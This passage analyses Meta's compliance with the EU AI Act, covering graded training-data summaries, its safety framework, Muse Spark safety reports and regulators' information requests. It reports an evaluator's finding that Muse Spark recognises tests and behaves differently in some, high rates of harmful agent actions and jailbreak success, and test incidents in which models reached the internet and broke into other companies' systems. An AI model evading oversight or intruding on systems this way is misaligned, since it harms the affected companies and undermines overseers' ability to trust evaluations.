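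The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which divides a summary into eight parts and checks it against 242 points. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension, and reflects roughly whether a rightsholder or user could act on the information.

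By 12 January 2026 the researchers had found only five summaries, none from a major provider, although the duty had applied since August 2025. The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 and graded 64 of them, according to its overview of the results, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The overview also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none. The table compares Meta with other large developers.

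| Company | Position on the Code | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not signed | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | Signed | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 8 | C, one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Mistral | Signed | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Amazon | Signed | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Microsoft | Signed | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
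| xAI | Signed one chapter | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Meta's grades are slightly worse than those of most signatories, but the same as Anthropic's for nearly all its models and better than Microsoft's for Phi-4. Signing the Code seems to make little difference to the grades, which is unsurprising because the Code does not cover the summary. The highest grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias, which received A+ on both scores. So a provider can fill in the template well, although a small developer may have fewer commercial secrets and lawsuits to worry about.

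Missing summaries may matter more legally than vague ones, because a provider with no summary has plainly not done its duty, while the AI Office can argue about whether a vague summary is "sufficiently detailed". The lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes 14 models from Google, a full signatory, and none from Meta. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open are not in any of the lab's lists, and the lab may not have looked for their summaries yet.

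The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation from 21 July, gave Meta's summary for the model 53.61% for transparency and 48.64% for usefulness. Meta did best on user data, with 86% for transparency and full marks for usefulness, and worst on synthetic data, with 16% and zero. Its answers on public datasets were 13% complete, and those on crawled data scored 24% for usefulness, partly because the list of websites was missing. The lab also deducted points for the links to other pages and could not find the first version of the summary.

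These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers chose which questions to ask and how to weigh them, and they made at least one copying error, calling Muse Spark "MAI Image 2", a Microsoft model, in their notes. The summary also got full marks for consistency in all eight parts, so repeating one vague sentence did not lower Meta's score there. Blankvoort and colleagues call low-quality summaries only potential breaches, so a low grade is not a finding that Meta broke the law.

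Stanford CRFM used a stricter standard when it assessed Meta on Llama 4. Meta satisfied five of the first 20 questions, which concern training data, by disclosing how it acquires data, its crawler, the products that supply user data, how it tells users about this, and the size of the dataset. It failed on the names of public datasets and licensors, synthetic data, languages, and the mix of websites. Several of the questions go well beyond the AI Act, such as where data labelers live and how much they earn.

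A comparison of Llama 4 and Muse Spark suggests that the EU duty has so far led Meta to disclose a few new facts but no dataset names. Meta disclosed nothing about synthetic data for Llama 4, but for Muse Spark it confirms that it used such data and gives some purposes, including model answers and image captions. It has become less precise about the amount of data, however. It gave an approximate figure for each Llama 4 model but gives only the range on the template for Muse Spark.

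### Meta's safety framework

No law requires Meta to publish its safety work in the EU, but it does so under a policy it updated on the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the new version would cover all its frontier releases, whether open, closed or available through an API.

The policy itself, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, deals with three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta's staff and sometimes outside experts work out how a disaster could happen and which abilities a model would need to contribute to it. They then test the model, typically before adding safeguards, and two executives place it in a tier:

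- A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to any of these scenarios. Meta can release it without special safeguards against them.
- A model is "high" if its release could contribute substantially to one. Meta can release it only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
- A model is "critical" if even developing it further could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. Meta then restricts access to the weights, and can continue development only if the risks are within acceptable levels.

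The executives are the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta also promises to publish a report on each new frontier model, explaining the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release it.

Much of this resembles the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories also define tiers in advance, link them to safeguards and justify each release in a report. Meta promises that the director of alignment and risk will have enough staff, money and computing power, which is close to Measure 8.2 of the Code. A gap analysis by Meta could therefore list many of its measures as equivalent to the Code's. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to deal with systemic risks, so Meta may be publishing more than it would have to as a signatory.

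The largest gap in Meta's framework is in the risks it covers. The Code requires signatories to assess manipulation of large populations and radiological and nuclear threats, which are not among Meta's three areas. Meta also includes only harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and leaves gradual ones to other company processes. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, and some of the effects it covers can build up slowly. A model that gradually distorted elections might fall outside Meta's framework but within Article 55. Meta may assess such risks through other processes, but it would have to show the AI Office that work too.

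### The reports on Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, the fourteenth business day after the model's launch. This is just within the longest delay the Code allows signatories for a Model Report, though the limit did not bind Meta. What Meta gave the AI Office before that date is not public.

Before safeguards were added, Meta's testers placed Muse Spark in the "high" tier for chemical and biological risks because they could not rule out that it would help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. After adding refusals and monitoring, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark with these safeguards refused 98% of dangerous biology requests on one benchmark, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4.

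The report also contains unfavourable results. Muse Spark gave forbidden answers 44.6% of the time when another language model attacked it over several turns of conversation, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether models take harmful actions when working as agents, Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while the other two models never did. Meta noted that its product did not yet offer the agent functions that would make some of these weaknesses dangerous.

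Meta also used outside testers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Meta found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

In July, Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available to outside developers as well. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta said it could no longer rule out that the model was in the "high" risk tier for cybersecurity before safeguards were applied. The model solved 92.9% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. Its rate of harmful actions in the agent test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta again judged the risk after safeguards to be moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating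 Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents to reason for longer, which Meta kept in the same risk tiers.

These findings also matter for the model's legal classification, because a company whose own tests suggest that its model could contribute to a biological catastrophe would find it very hard to persuade the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk. The table compares Meta's publications with the four duties in Article 55.

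| Duty | What Meta has published | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | Results of many benchmarks and attacks, including on a version without safety training | Meta chooses the outside testers and the tests |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at EU level | Tiers and safeguards for three catastrophic risks | Narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk |
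| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | A general promise to identify incidents and report critical ones "as appropriate" | No deadline, while the Act requires reports "without undue delay" |
| Adequate cybersecurity | A one-page outline of access controls, monitoring and investigations | No results from an attempt to steal the weights |

Meta has published strong evidence that it meets the first duty, but much less for the last two. This does not show a breach, because Article 55 requires Meta to fulfil these duties but not to publish evidence that it has. Publishing detailed security results would also help thieves. But the AI Office would need more than these documents to find Meta's measures adequate.

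On 5 August 2026, three days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, the firm running the test, had mistakenly given the model internet access, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular said the cause was the same configuration problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

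It is unclear whether Meta had to report this to the AI Office. The AI Office interprets the reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition requires serious harm, and Meta did not name the victim or describe the damage. In the statement that Claims Journal quoted, Meta explained the cause but did not mention reporting it to a regulator.

### The AI Office's first requests

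The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents providers in the EU, describes them from the recipients' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not find them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

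Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared their documents, checked how the Act classifies their models, and either signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". But the Act requires non-signatories such as Meta to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters of the Code. If the AI Office does expect non-signatories to follow the chapters, it is using the Code as the standard for everyone, as critics such as Ebers feared. However, the wording is a lawyer's paraphrase and may be less careful than the requests themselves.

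Two days later, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the requests in an interview, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
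- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission's question about outside evaluators concerns the measure that can most plausibly be said to go beyond the Act. Asking the question doesn't necessarily mean the Commission considers outside evaluation compulsory. A company that relies on its own testers can answer that it gives outside evaluators no access and explain why its testing is still adequate. But it now has to give that explanation, and its answer may become the first practical test of the dispute.

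The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. According to Virkkunen, it approached developers that had not published the summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine.

### Whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny

It is not publicly known whether Meta received one of the August requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and when Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

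We can only guess from Virkkunen's reasons whether the Commission wrote to Meta. Meta had published summaries for Muse Spark and Muse Image in July, so it had at least not ignored the duty to publish them. It may still have failed to answer informal questions about copyright. On safety, she said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the months before. Signatories can hold such dialogue in the Signatory Taskforce. Meta doesn't have that forum, so it is a plausible recipient of a letter. But non-signatories can also talk to the AI Office, and Meta may have done so.

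The copyright requests went to more than 30 recipients, and the public list had only 21 full signatories and xAI, so at least nine recipients were not on it. This is weak evidence that non-signatories received special attention, because many more developers are outside the Code than inside it.

The next companies the Commission is known to have questioned, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked them in November 2026 for more information about their safety incidents. In OpenAI's case, an AI agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet during a test and had then broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed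 their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission asked detailed questions about a serious incident even though both companies had signed all three chapters, which weakens the idea that signing keeps the regulator away. The report did not mention Meta, which had disclosed a similar incident. Meta's case may have been less serious, or the Commission may have questioned Meta in private.

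The Commission warned that non-signatories might receive more requests. After four months of enforcement, it is still unclear whether they do, because the Commission has not published how many requests each company received. The known reasons for questioning a company so far are incidents, missing summaries, unanswered letters and a lack of earlier dialogue. Only the last is clearly connected with not signing the Code.

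In an open letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the AI Office to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Their criticism applies equally to Meta's reports and those of signatories.

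### Voluntary schemes in the United States and Britain

Meta's conduct in the United States is a rough check on whether it objects to voluntary oversight in general, and in June 2026 it seemed to. The US government had invited developers to submit their most capable models for security review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which cites the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined in May. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) reported that officials had been pressing Meta by email and that the New York Times report was based on accounts from four people.

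Meta did not reject the US testing scheme as it had the EU code. It said, "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026). *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Meta staff were due to discuss the testing with the president's advisers on 4 August, together with the other three companies. Claims Journal reported that the government had also told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the tests. That removed a difficulty that the EU's rules still pose for Meta. It is not clear whether Meta ever signed the testing agreement.

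Meta did sign a broader White House accord in September, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. In December the six companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

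Meta's promise to hire an auditor weakens the explanation that it refused to sign the Code out of a general dislike of outside scrutiny. Meta had already paid or invited outsiders to test its models. But the American commitment is looser than the Code's. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, whereas the Code sets terms for outside evaluators' access to models and limits delays in publishing their findings. Meta could consistently accept an auditor of its own choosing and reject those terms. It also had political reasons to cooperate with the White House, whose help Kaplan had sought against European rules.

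In Britain, Meta agreed to let the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), monitor Muse, its new AI agent for consumers. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on 24 November, describes a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which the regulator will use to examine the technology and users' experience as the product develops. The scheme covers one product and mainly the handling of personal data, so Meta took on far less than it would have by signing the Code. The ICO had reminded Meta of its legal responsibilities before the launch, which gave the company a practical reason to cooperate.
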